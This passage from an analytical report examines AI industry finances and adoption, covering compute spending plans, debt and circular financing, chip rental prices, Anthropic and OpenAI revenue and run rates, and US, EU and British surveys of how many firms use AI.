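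OpenAI's best-known spending figure is a plan, not a total of signed contracts. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, relays a Financial Times report on a presentation that OpenAI prepared for a computing deal. The presentation showed about $856 billion for computing power and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. In February, OpenAI had given investors a target of around $600 billion for compute alone, so part of the increase may reflect a change of definition. If OpenAI spends about $50 billion in 2026, as planned, it would have to average about $200 billion a year over the remaining four years. Most of the plan is therefore a forecast that assumes OpenAI will become a much larger company.

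### Where the money comes from

Until recently, the big technology companies could pay for data centres out of their profits. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow (the cash they generate minus their capital spending) at $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over that period. In the third quarter alone, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Reuters reported, in a story carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, that Alphabet's was minus $9.07 billion, after minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter, its first negative quarter in 22 years as a public company.

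These companies are still profitable. Alphabet made a net profit of $26.2 billion in the same quarter, and a European fine and stocking up on chips it sells to other companies also reduced its cash flow. But the companies can no longer cover the expansion from current income, so they have to use savings, borrow or find partners.

OpenAI has no such profits to draw on. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), the company is on track to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, well above its forecasts, and another $40 billion in 2027. In a July presentation, OpenAI projected that it would use $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, down from the $305 billion it projected in May. Planned compute spending can rise while planned cash use falls if OpenAI expects more revenue, or if partners build the data centres and OpenAI pays rent later.

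Debt finances much of this spending. Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026), a repost of financial commentary, cites Bloomberg data showing that loans for data centres in Asia and the Pacific have risen from almost nothing to $49 billion within several years. It also reports that the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implies a 68 percent chance of default within five years, and that the company's bonds yield close to 18 percent. A repost is a weak source, and insurance prices usually overstate the risk of default because sellers charge extra for bearing it. But if the yield is even roughly right, CoreWeave can hardly finance new chips with ordinary bonds.

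Suppliers also invest in AI companies, and some of that money comes back to them as sales. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion. tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez* reports that in November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Nvidia's rival AMD will buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and expects to supply more than $20 billion of hardware.

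Critics use the term "circular financing" for deals in which a cloud company invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the investor's servers. If the investment is $10 billion, the cloud company reports $10 billion of sales without any outside customer having paid for AI. The sales and chips are real, but they show only that the investor expects future demand.

This argument applies only partly to Anthropic. Amazon's investments in Anthropic, including promised ones, equal 30 percent of what Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon. For Google, the figure is 35 percent. Most of the money for these payments will therefore have to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

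Nvidia supports its customers by guaranteeing up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, including $105 billion of credit support for a data centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. The credit support costs Nvidia little as long as OpenAI pays its rent. If OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia could have to pay while demand for its chips was falling.

### Shortage or overbuilding?

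Companies may be spending this much because demand for compute already exceeds supply, or they may be betting on future customers.

Companies that sell compute favour the first reading. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, made the same point in November.

Prices are better evidence of demand for AI chips than sellers' statements are. By May 2026, the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its capacity, even though such compute typically costs more per unit, according to Tom's Hardware.

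A shortage of chips does not necessarily mean a shortage of AI for paying customers. Anthropic uses most of its compute for training, research and internal work, which is a bet on future sales. Meta acknowledges that it is building ahead of its income. It expects its Muse model, which is expensive to run, to become profitable only after running costs fall more than tenfold and sales grow. Lead times also force companies to guess future demand. Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, and Alphabet expects its servers to last six years and its data centres up to 40.

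Nvidia's November results support the first reading, at least up to October. The company also raised its growth forecast for the following financial year from about 70 to 75 percent. Its revenue forecast for the current quarter, $130 billion, is 12 percent above the previous quarter, but the current quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4 percent. If Nvidia is selling everything it can make, that 4 percent reflects its suppliers' limits and is weak evidence about demand.

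Rental prices began to slip after the quarter ended. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, relays the finding that rents in multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's best chips had fallen by 30 to 40 percent within weeks.

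That figure comes from one executive at a company that runs AI models for others, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese report on the same story. The other evidence is milder:

- Eugene Cheah, head of the AI company Featherless AI, signed leases of three to five years at up to 20 percent below October's average.
- The price tracker Ornn recorded a fall of 8.8 percent in the hourly price of Nvidia's B200 chip between 8 and 24 November.
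- SpaceX cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 to $10–12 an hour, though its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that large clusters for training were still getting more expensive.
- At one trading event for chip contracts, 59 percent of participants wanted to sell and 23 percent to buy.

Even SpaceX's lower price is high by past standards. If each chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, $10–12 an hour is $4.00–4.75 per H100-equivalent, more than the $1.50–3.00 that Denain and Wu assumed for 2024 and 2025. The comparison is rough, because small groups of chips rented at short notice always cost more than chips under long contracts, but it does not suggest that prices have collapsed.

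Part of the surplus comes from new American export rules, which threaten to cut Chinese companies off from the chips they were renting in Southeast Asia. Freedom Bunker relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Owners there have begun selling chips that were already in use. The Chinese customers still want the compute, so these sales don't show that interest in AI is fading, though the reason makes little difference to a data centre owner with a loan to repay.

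Other reports of spare capacity are harder to explain by export rules. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who say start-ups are quietly trying to pass on rented capacity. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic has returned chips to SpaceX. Freedom Bunker puts the number at 50,000 H200s, an older model. That would be only about 4 percent of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The company has also recently taken on other spare capacity from SpaceX, so it may be exchanging old chips for better ones.

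Broader price data shows less of a fall. *周末鬼故事多一則？*, from the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網, cites a 3 December TechCrunch report that the indices of three price trackers, including Ornn, had stayed fairly stable. This suggests that chips are poorly distributed among companies more than that there are too many. However, most of the data comes from smaller cloud companies, while the giants that dominate demand buy and rent under private contracts.

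The strongest reason to worry about overbuilding is that growth in customers' spending has slowed sharply, even though their use of AI has soared. *AI* (2026), the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's summary of an Axios report, also says that the rent for H100 chips rose over 2026 while the price of tokens fell. If these trends continue, companies that rent chips to sell tokens will pay more and earn less, however heavily they use the chips.

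On balance, a real shortage explains most of the spending up to October 2026, while the commitments beyond 2027 are bets. The November price falls are too small, and too hard to separate from the effects of export rules, to show that the bets have failed. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, offer an early test because the periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027.

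## Usage and revenue records

The new data centres will recover their costs only if customers keep buying the services that run in them. Those customers' bills are also some of the best evidence of routine use. A manager can answer "yes" to a survey about AI use because a colleague once tried a chatbot. Metered AI services charge for every token, so the bill grows only when someone uses the model, and occasional experiments are unlikely to produce a large bill month after month.

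Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage fees. In the first nine months of 2026, it took in $26.3 billion in usage fees and $6.9 billion in subscriptions, according to Sacra. Opus 5.5, its model for complex work, cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If a customer sends four tokens for every one it gets back, $100,000 buys about 14 billion tokens, counting both input and output.

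Subscriptions are weaker evidence of use because the price is the same whether or not anyone logs in. Deloitte, for example, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, but that number doesn't show how much they use it.

### Booked revenue

Anthropic booked $4.59 billion of revenue in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. It overtook OpenAI in the second quarter.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
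|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |

The OpenAI figures all come from leaks. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, takes the 2025 figure from the audited accounts that Zitron obtained. The second-quarter figure is from Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). The third-quarter figure is from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, which cites an unnamed person.

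Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Without price cuts and discounts, which cost the company about $600 million, growth would still have been only 52 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames unpopular models, strong competition from GPT-6 Astra and customers' objections to Anthropic's data retention rules. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, though OpenAI grew by about 50 percent in the same months.

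Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic books the full price and treats the cloud company's fee as a cost. OpenAI books only its own share of such sales (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). This matters because cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

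The size of the fees is unclear. Reuters calculated that cloud partners keep about 16 percent of what they sell. But Anthropic's payments to partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half, an increase equal to about 35 percent of its marketplace sales. Some of that money may have gone to other kinds of partner. Under OpenAI's method, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been between $14.1 billion and $15.7 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI's.

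### OpenAI's run rate of $70 billion, or $50 billion

In late September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, here meaning its run rate, was close to $70 billion. Less than two weeks later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors the September figure was almost $50 billion. OpenAI booked about $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter.

OpenAI's booked revenue for the quarter is too low for $70 billion to be the run rate of its own sales. That run rate means revenue of about $5.8 billion a month. If OpenAI had earned that much in September, only $4.2 billion would be left for July and August, or $2.1 billion a month. That is less than its monthly average in the second quarter, so sales would have had to shrink over the summer and then almost triple in a month. A run rate of $50 billion is much more plausible, since it implies $4.2 billion in September and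 an average of $2.9 billion a month in July and August.

Accounts differ on where the other $20 billion came from. Reuters' source said the higher figure was mainly an attempt at a direct comparison with Anthropic. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* similarly reports that it counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships. But according to Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?*, investors had taken an old estimate of $40 billion and added 70 percent growth. That makes $68 billion, the figure CNBC had reported. The first explanation would mean that OpenAI's partners were keeping close to $20 billion a year from sales connected with its models, while the second would mean that the extra revenue never existed.

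Anthropic publishes its formula for run-rate revenue, which OnlyCFO quotes in *Anthropic's S-1*. The company multiplies the past 28 days of usage fees by 13, multiplies monthly subscription fees by 12, and adds the results. This gave $71 billion on 30 September and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

Anthropic booked about $35 billion in revenue over the twelve months to September, half of its run rate at the end of that period. Its revenue for 2025 was also about half of its year-end run rate, which was about $9 billion, a figure that the software developer Willison (2026) collected from the company's announcements.

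Run rates are still useful for seeing when growth changes. Anthropic's run rate reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, so it rose only 9 percent in the next two months and then 14 percent in October alone. Mowshowitz had guessed that growth would pick up again in the fourth quarter, and so far he seems to be right.

### Large accounts

More than 11,900 organisations each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the twelve months to September, up from more than 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express. Of these, more than 1,900 brought in at least $1 million and around 250 at least $10 million. Sacra puts the combined spending of the 11,900 at $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue. The other 40 million or so customers spent an average of about $230.

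Anthropic's revenue is concentrated even among its large accounts. About 10,000 of them spent less than $1 million each, or less than $10 billion together. The 1,900 biggest must therefore have spent more than $16 billion, which is at least 45 percent of the company's total revenue.

*Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers that Anthropic did not name provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic is becoming less dependent on its largest customers. Two customers accounted for 24 percent of revenue in 2025, whereas the top five accounted for 21 percent in the third quarter of 2026. A large account can also represent many smaller users if the customer builds Claude into its own product and sells it.

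A company can spend $100,000 a year without having reached scaled use. That amount pays for about 417 of Anthropic's standard team subscriptions at $20 a month, or 83 premium ones at $100. A software company with 80 employees could give everyone a premium subscription. At a bank with 10,000 employees, standard subscriptions would cover 4 percent of the staff, which might be one department or a large pilot. Accounts of $10 million or more are much less likely to be pilots, but there are only about 250 of them.

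These customer counts do not show what share of all businesses use AI routinely, because Anthropic reports only on those that buy from it.

OpenAI's revenue is an even weaker guide to business use, since much of it comes from individuals. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), about 100 million people or organisations pay for ChatGPT, equal to 8.5 percent of its weekly users. If they paid an average of $15 a month, they would bring in $4.5 billion a quarter, nearly half of OpenAI's revenue. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports that the business share is growing.

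### How much of the use is software writing?

Writing software is the most visible business use of these models. In Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Could Steal SpaceX’s IPO Crown*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, calls the coding agent Claude Code "the biggest catalyst" of Anthropic's growth. You and Bye suggest that revenue accelerated in 2026 because coding agents became good enough around the release of Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They compare this to the launch of ChatGPT, when OpenAI's revenue jumped more than tenfold and then grew more slowly.

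By a rough estimate, Claude Code made up a sixth of Anthropic's sales in mid-February, less than this attention suggests. Its run rate passed $2.5 billion that month, and Anthropic's total was about $16 billion if it grew at a steady rate from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April. The estimate leaves out programmers who use Claude through another company's coding tool, so coding as a whole must have had a larger share.

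Anthropic's Economic Index matches what people do with Claude to the tasks of hundreds of occupations. In India, 45.2 percent of tasks belonged to software occupations, according to The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026). This share is probably higher than in most countries because India has an unusually large software services industry. Four regions where much of this industry is based account for more than half of Indian use of Claude.

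The index counts tasks, and tasks differ in how many tokens they use, which matters when comparing the index with revenue. A coding agent reads files, runs tests and corrects its own mistakes, so one coding task can use far more tokens than a request to polish an email. If coding made up 45 percent of tasks and each coding task used five times as many tokens as any other, coding would account for about 80 percent of tokens.

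Anthropic's index also covers only Claude users, and OpenAI's reports cover only its own business customers. Usage of different companies' models can be compared on a website that sells access to many of them, but its customers are not typical either. On one such site, OpenRouter, the inexpensive GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens in one week of August 2026, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Sacra notes OpenRouter's warning that token counts do not translate directly into users or spending.

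Payment records do not depend on a single AI developer. Ramp, an American company that issues business payment cards, uses its customers' payments to track how many of them buy AI services. These records can include small purchases by firms that no AI developer would mention in a prospectus. However, they cover only Ramp's customers and miss free use. They could also miss sales through cloud marketplaces, because a firm that buys Claude through its Amazon account pays Amazon. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through this channel, so the gap could be large, especially for big companies.

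### What a large bill can hide

Rolfes thinks Claude is moving beyond "isolated experiments" into "production-level API workflows". An API is an interface that lets a customer's software call Claude. Spending supports his view but does not prove that the work is routine.

A customer can spend enough on experiments alone to be included in Anthropic's count of large customers. In September, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had helped identify an enzyme system by searching biological datasets for 21 hours, using 210 million tokens. At Opus 5.5's prices and the same mix of input and output as before, a customer would pay about $1,500 for such a search. A laboratory that ran a different search every five or six days would spend $100,000 a year, enough to be included in the count.

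Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, describes both automation that managers imposed and experimentation that employees started. Companies that agree to talk to their supplier are not a representative sample, but if even they are still experimenting, paying for AI is not a reliable sign that a company has finished experimenting with it.

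Models released in the six months to September accounted for more than 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to OnlyCFO. Companies with finished systems often keep the model they have tested, because a new one may behave differently. The rapid turnover therefore suggests that much of the spending is on tools such as coding agents, where switching models is easy, or on systems that customers are still changing. It fits with heavy daily use better than with thousands of finished systems running unchanged in the background.

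Some spending is waste. According to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an AI consultant said that a client had accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month. This is hard to believe, because it would be about 13 percent of Anthropic's average monthly revenue of $3.9 billion in the second quarter. One customer did provide 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, so the amount is possible, but a second-hand story about an anonymous client is poor evidence. A mistake of that size would also distort Anthropic's annual run rate, adding $6.5 billion if it fell within the 28 days used in the calculation.

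Low prices can inflate use too. OpenAI has cut prices to win customers, and it lost about $1.09 for every dollar it earned in the third quarter, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. That loss includes the cost of developing new models, so it does not show that OpenAI sells tokens at a loss. Anthropic's cost of revenue was 15 percent of its sales in the first half of 2026, so its paying customers as a group covered the cost of serving them several times over. Some of those customers may be start-ups that sell Claude's output below cost and cover the loss with investors' money.

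Between 5 and 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Over nine months, that comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these customers probably include other AI developers that train their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic books this money as ordinary sales, and the chips that produced the answers were serving customers, but a rival that trains on the answers is using them to develop its own models.

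### Retention and contracts

The best way to separate trials from routine use is to follow the same customers over time. A company testing a tool will eventually cancel or expand its use, while renewal, especially at full price, indicates that a company depends on the tool. Before the prospectus came out, Rolfes said in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that investors needed to know how long contracts last and how many customers consistently pay the same amount.

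Anthropic has since published a *net revenue retention* of about 900 percent, meaning that customers who paid at least $1 in the third quarter of 2025 spent, as a group, about nine times as much in the third quarter of 2026. The calculation includes customers who left but excludes individuals on Pro and Max subscriptions. Protos' *Anthropic outranks most IPOs in history* compares this figure with about 150 percent for the data company Snowflake when it went public.

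The figure is very high, but it doesn't show how many customers left. Suppose ten companies each spent $100 in the first quarter. If nine of them cancelled and the tenth raised its spending to $9,000, net revenue retention would be 900 percent. OnlyCFO recommends medians for this reason, and median retention in the example is zero. Protos also criticises the figure for omitting Pro and Max subscribers, which makes it impossible to tell how many of them cancel.

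Still, the figure limits how much of Anthropic's revenue could have come from new customers. The company had revenue of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If Pro and Max subscribers paid a fifth of that, other customers paid $1.1 billion. Nine times that amount is $10 billion, or about 59 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Most of that quarter's revenue would then have come from business customers and developers who were already paying a year earlier. Many of them probably began with small trials, and at least some must have expanded well beyond those.

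More than half of Anthropic's customers spending at least $100,000 a year used both its developer platform and one of its applications in the third quarter, up from around 30 percent at the end of 2025. This fits the idea that companies start with one use and add others, although a second product may begin as another pilot.

Few of Anthropic's customers have signed long contracts. At the end of September, the company had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet booked, equal to about ten weeks of sales at its run rate. Rolfes had described its revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's own spending commitments were due in the twelve months after September, roughly five times its contracted revenue.

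## Official surveys of how many firms use AI

Statistical offices measure AI use among businesses in general, not just one developer's customers, by sampling firms from a national register and asking whether they use AI. The US Census Bureau does this every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey.

### How the Census Bureau counts firms

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a yearly sample of about 1.2 million businesses, drawn from the bureau's register of employers at the same rate for nearly every combination of industry and state. The bureau splits the sample into six panels of about 200,000 and contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questions every 12 weeks for a year. The survey excludes farms, government bodies and self-employed people without staff.

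Answering the survey is voluntary. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10 percent, or about 117,000 businesses, over 12 weeks in the winter of 2025–26.

The bureau weights each reply by the number of firms it represents. If it samples one firm in five and a tenth of them reply, each reply stands for 50 firms. The bureau raises the weights in states, industries and size classes where few firms answered, but it can't correct for a difference in response rates between AI users and non-users within those groups. If 12 percent of users replied but only 9.5 percent of non-users, a true rate of AI use of 20 percent would come out as 24 percent. A steady bias would distort the level more than the trend.

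The bureau calculates the published percentage by dividing the total weight of the firms that said yes by the total weight of all firms that answered the question. The weights represent numbers of firms, not employees. If a town has 99 shops with five employees each and one bank with 5,000, and only the bank uses AI, the rate is 1 percent. Weighted by employment, it is 91 percent. Because most firms are small, small businesses largely determine the national figure.

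### Three wordings of one question

The bureau has changed its main AI question twice. At first it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it replaced those words with "in any of its business functions", which adds bookkeeping, marketing and emails. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* traces that change to a presidential order of 29 September, which told federal agencies to use the new name for the same technology.

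| Wording | First reading | Last reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7% (September 2023) | About 10% (September 2025) |
| AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3% (16 November 2025) | 24.6% (4 October 2026) |
| "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 24.2% (18 October 2026) | 25.0% (1 November 2026) |

The later readings come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that reproduces the bureau's figures. Each date marks the end of the two-week period the firms described.

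Joining the first two series makes AI use appear to jump by seven points in about two months. Nearly all of that jump must come from the change in wording, because the rate on the broader question rose by only 0.4 points in the next six weeks. No single factor converts one series into the other. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that among firms with at least 250 employees, the rate went from about 12 percent on the old question in September 2025 to about 30 percent on the new one by February. That is a factor of 2.5, compared with about 1.7 for all firms, though some of that difference may be real growth.

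The latest change of name seems to have confused some respondents. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent in the first survey with the new wording, while "no" fell from 65.8 to 61.9 percent. The small drop in "yes" is therefore poor evidence that firms stopped using AI. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent. The bureau has not explained the jump in "do not know" answers, and nobody has shown that the new name caused it.

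The AI use rate rose by 7.3 percentage points between November 2025 and early October 2026, a period in which the question's wording did not change. Growth sped up, from 2.5 points in the first 22 weeks to 4.8 in the next 24. Single readings are noisy (the rate fell by 1.4 points between two surveys in early 2026 and then recovered), but noise does not explain such a long rise. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that use as measured by the old question grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, from a much lower base.

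Firms have also become better at predicting their own adoption. According to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper summarised by TechInformed, businesses in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. The readings that Kent Applied reproduces for that quarter average about 20.5 percent, which is also very close to the forecast.

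AI adoption is growing fast for a business technology, but much more slowly than AI revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, while the share of American firms using AI rose by less than 50% in roughly the same period. New adopters can explain only a little of that revenue growth, which is consistent with Anthropic's high net revenue retention.

### Which firms say yes

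Willison averaged six successive surveys, up to the one for 4 October 2026, to smooth out the noise in each size class.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Over the same six surveys, the rate for all firms averaged 23.3 percent, the same as for firms with one to four employees. The rate for the largest firms was 40.7 percent, but they had little effect on the average.

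Firms of different sizes also adopted AI at different times. From December 2025 to May 2026, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Fewer than 20 percent of the smallest firms used AI in May. Their average reached 23.3 percent by October, which suggests that they account for much of the faster growth since May.

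Short-term changes in the results for large firms are less reliable because the sample includes fewer of them. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo published a chart, "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies", based on a dip from about 14 to 12 percent over a few weeks on the old question. The chart attracted a lot of attention. On the new question, the adoption rate for firms in the same size class rose by about 10 percentage points between February and October 2026.

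AI use varies even more by industry than by firm size. In the survey that closed on 3 May, 19.8 percent of firms nationally used AI, compared with 39.7 percent in the information sector (which includes software and publishing), 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and about 14 percent in retail. In early October, 27.6 percent of firms in health care and social assistance used AI, although Kent Applied notes that nursing homes and similar facilities used it at about half the rate of doctors' offices.

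### The European Union and Britain

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, combines harmonised national surveys of enterprises with at least 10 employees. In its latest results, 19.95 percent of these enterprises used AI technologies in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024 (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement*, 2025). Adoption had risen only from 7.7 percent in 2021 to 8.1 percent in 2023.

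The share of businesses using AI varies eightfold across EU countries. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* lists Denmark at 42 percent, Finland at 37.8 percent and Sweden at 35 percent, compared with 8.4 percent in Poland and 5.2 percent in Romania. The most common use was analysing written language, at 11.8 percent of enterprises.

Europe's 20 percent looks close to the 17 to 18 percent that the Census Bureau measured in late 2025. Unlike Eurostat, the bureau includes firms with fewer than 10 employees, but excluding them would probably raise the American rate by only one or two percentage points, since the rate among American firms with 10 to 49 employees is close to the national average. The difference in the surveys' questions is a bigger obstacle to comparing the rates. Eurostat counts firms that use particular technologies, whereas the Census Bureau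 asks about the use of AI in general over the past two weeks.

Britain's Office for National Statistics found in its Management and Expectations Survey that 9 percent of firms used AI in 2023. That figure is too old to describe British business now, and it is very hard to reconcile with a Bank of England panel in which 71 percent of firms were using AI at the end of 2025.

### What executives report

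The Bank of England's figure appears in *Firm Data on AI*. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks recruited most of the executives, and a university ran the Australian survey. The organisers of the American and British panels check by telephone that respondents hold the jobs they claim, and do not pay them.

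On average, 69 percent of firms were using AI: 78 percent in the United States, 71 in Britain, 65 in Germany and 59 in Australia. These figures are weighted by employment everywhere except Australia, so the average is roughly the share of jobs at firms that use AI, rather than the share of firms.

Weighting by employment explains only part of the gap between the American result of 78 percent and the Census Bureau's. In the same winter, the bureau's rate was 18 percent when weighted by firm and 32 percent when weighted by employment, which is still 46 points lower.

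The form of the question probably explains some of the rest. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list that included text generation, machine learning for data, image processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and asked which ones their business "currently" used. A list reminds people of technologies they might not think of as AI, and "currently" is looser than the last two weeks. An older American survey shows how much a list can matter. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that just under 6 percent of firms used at least one of five AI-related technologies in 2018. In 2023, 3.7 percent of firms said they used AI, though AI use is very unlikely to have fallen in between.

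Results also depend on who answers the survey. A chief executive who has agreed to join a central bank's panel may know more about the firm's software, or be keener on it, than whoever answers the Census Bureau's emailed survey. The bureau's figure may well be too low. In its winter survey, firms that reported workers using AI for their tasks accounted for 41 percent of employment. Allen cites a separate survey of individuals in which about 41 percent used generative AI for work. Unless the two surveys cover very different groups, both can be right only if nearly everyone in those firms uses AI and nearly nobody elsewhere does. It is more likely that many employers don't know their staff are using AI.

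Yotzov and colleagues also asked the executives how much they used AI themselves. The executives averaged 1.5 hours a week; 28 percent did not use it at all, and 7 percent used it for more than five hours. In Britain the average had risen from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year. American employees reported 1.8 hours in a companion survey, less than 5 percent of a 40-hour week. Hours of personal use are one of the few direct measures of intensity in these surveys, but they exclude AI that runs unattended, such as a voice agent that answers a company's telephones.

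More than 90 percent of executives said AI had made no difference to employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89 percent reported no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee. Yotzov and colleagues turned the answers into averages by assigning a value to each category, such as 7.5 percent for any effect above 5 percent. The average effect was a productivity gain of 0.29 percent and almost no change in employment. Over the next three years, executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent.

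These answers make it unlikely that most of the 69 percent had rebuilt their business around AI by early 2026. They are weaker evidence that the firms were still running pilots, because a company whose staff all write emails with a chatbot is using AI routinely, even if its sales per employee don't change.

### Depth of use

Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, points out that a business whose workers need AI to make what it sells and one that has only automated customer service both count as users. Trials and full deployments also count the same. The franchise company with an AI voice agent in five of its 2,300 locations would answer yes to the Census Bureau, as it would if it had the agent in all of them.

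Asking firms only whether they use AI puts an upper limit on how many use it at scale, but not a lower one. If a quarter of American firms say they use AI, at most a quarter use it at scale, apart from those that don't know or don't report that they use it. The answers don't show whether most users have moved beyond pilots.

The closest official measure of how deeply firms use AI comes from extra questions that the bureau added between November 2025 and February 2026. It asked firms which of 15 business functions they used AI in, what tasks workers used it for, and whether they had changed their training, workflows or technology spending. Bonney and colleagues report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in three functions or fewer. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52 percent of firms using AI), strategy and business development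 (45 percent) and IT (41 percent).

The other 43 percent or so of users had AI in at least four functions, which is roughly 8 percent of all firms. Use across a whole business was therefore rare last winter. Scaled use within one function could still have been common, because a firm that handles every customer call with AI but uses it for nothing else would be among the 57 percent with AI in three or fewer functions. Counting functions can also overstate how much a firm uses AI, since small trials in six departments count for more than one finished system.

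Firms also use AI for a narrow range of tasks. Workers used generative AI for writing or editing in 85 percent of cases, and 65 percent of firms used it for three tasks or fewer. Two thirds of users said AI helped with existing tasks but did not replace any or create new ones. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number. Only 2 percent of firms reported cutting jobs because of AI.

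Firms that used AI in more functions tended to perform better commercially. This could mean that AI helps, or that successful firms have more money to spend on it.

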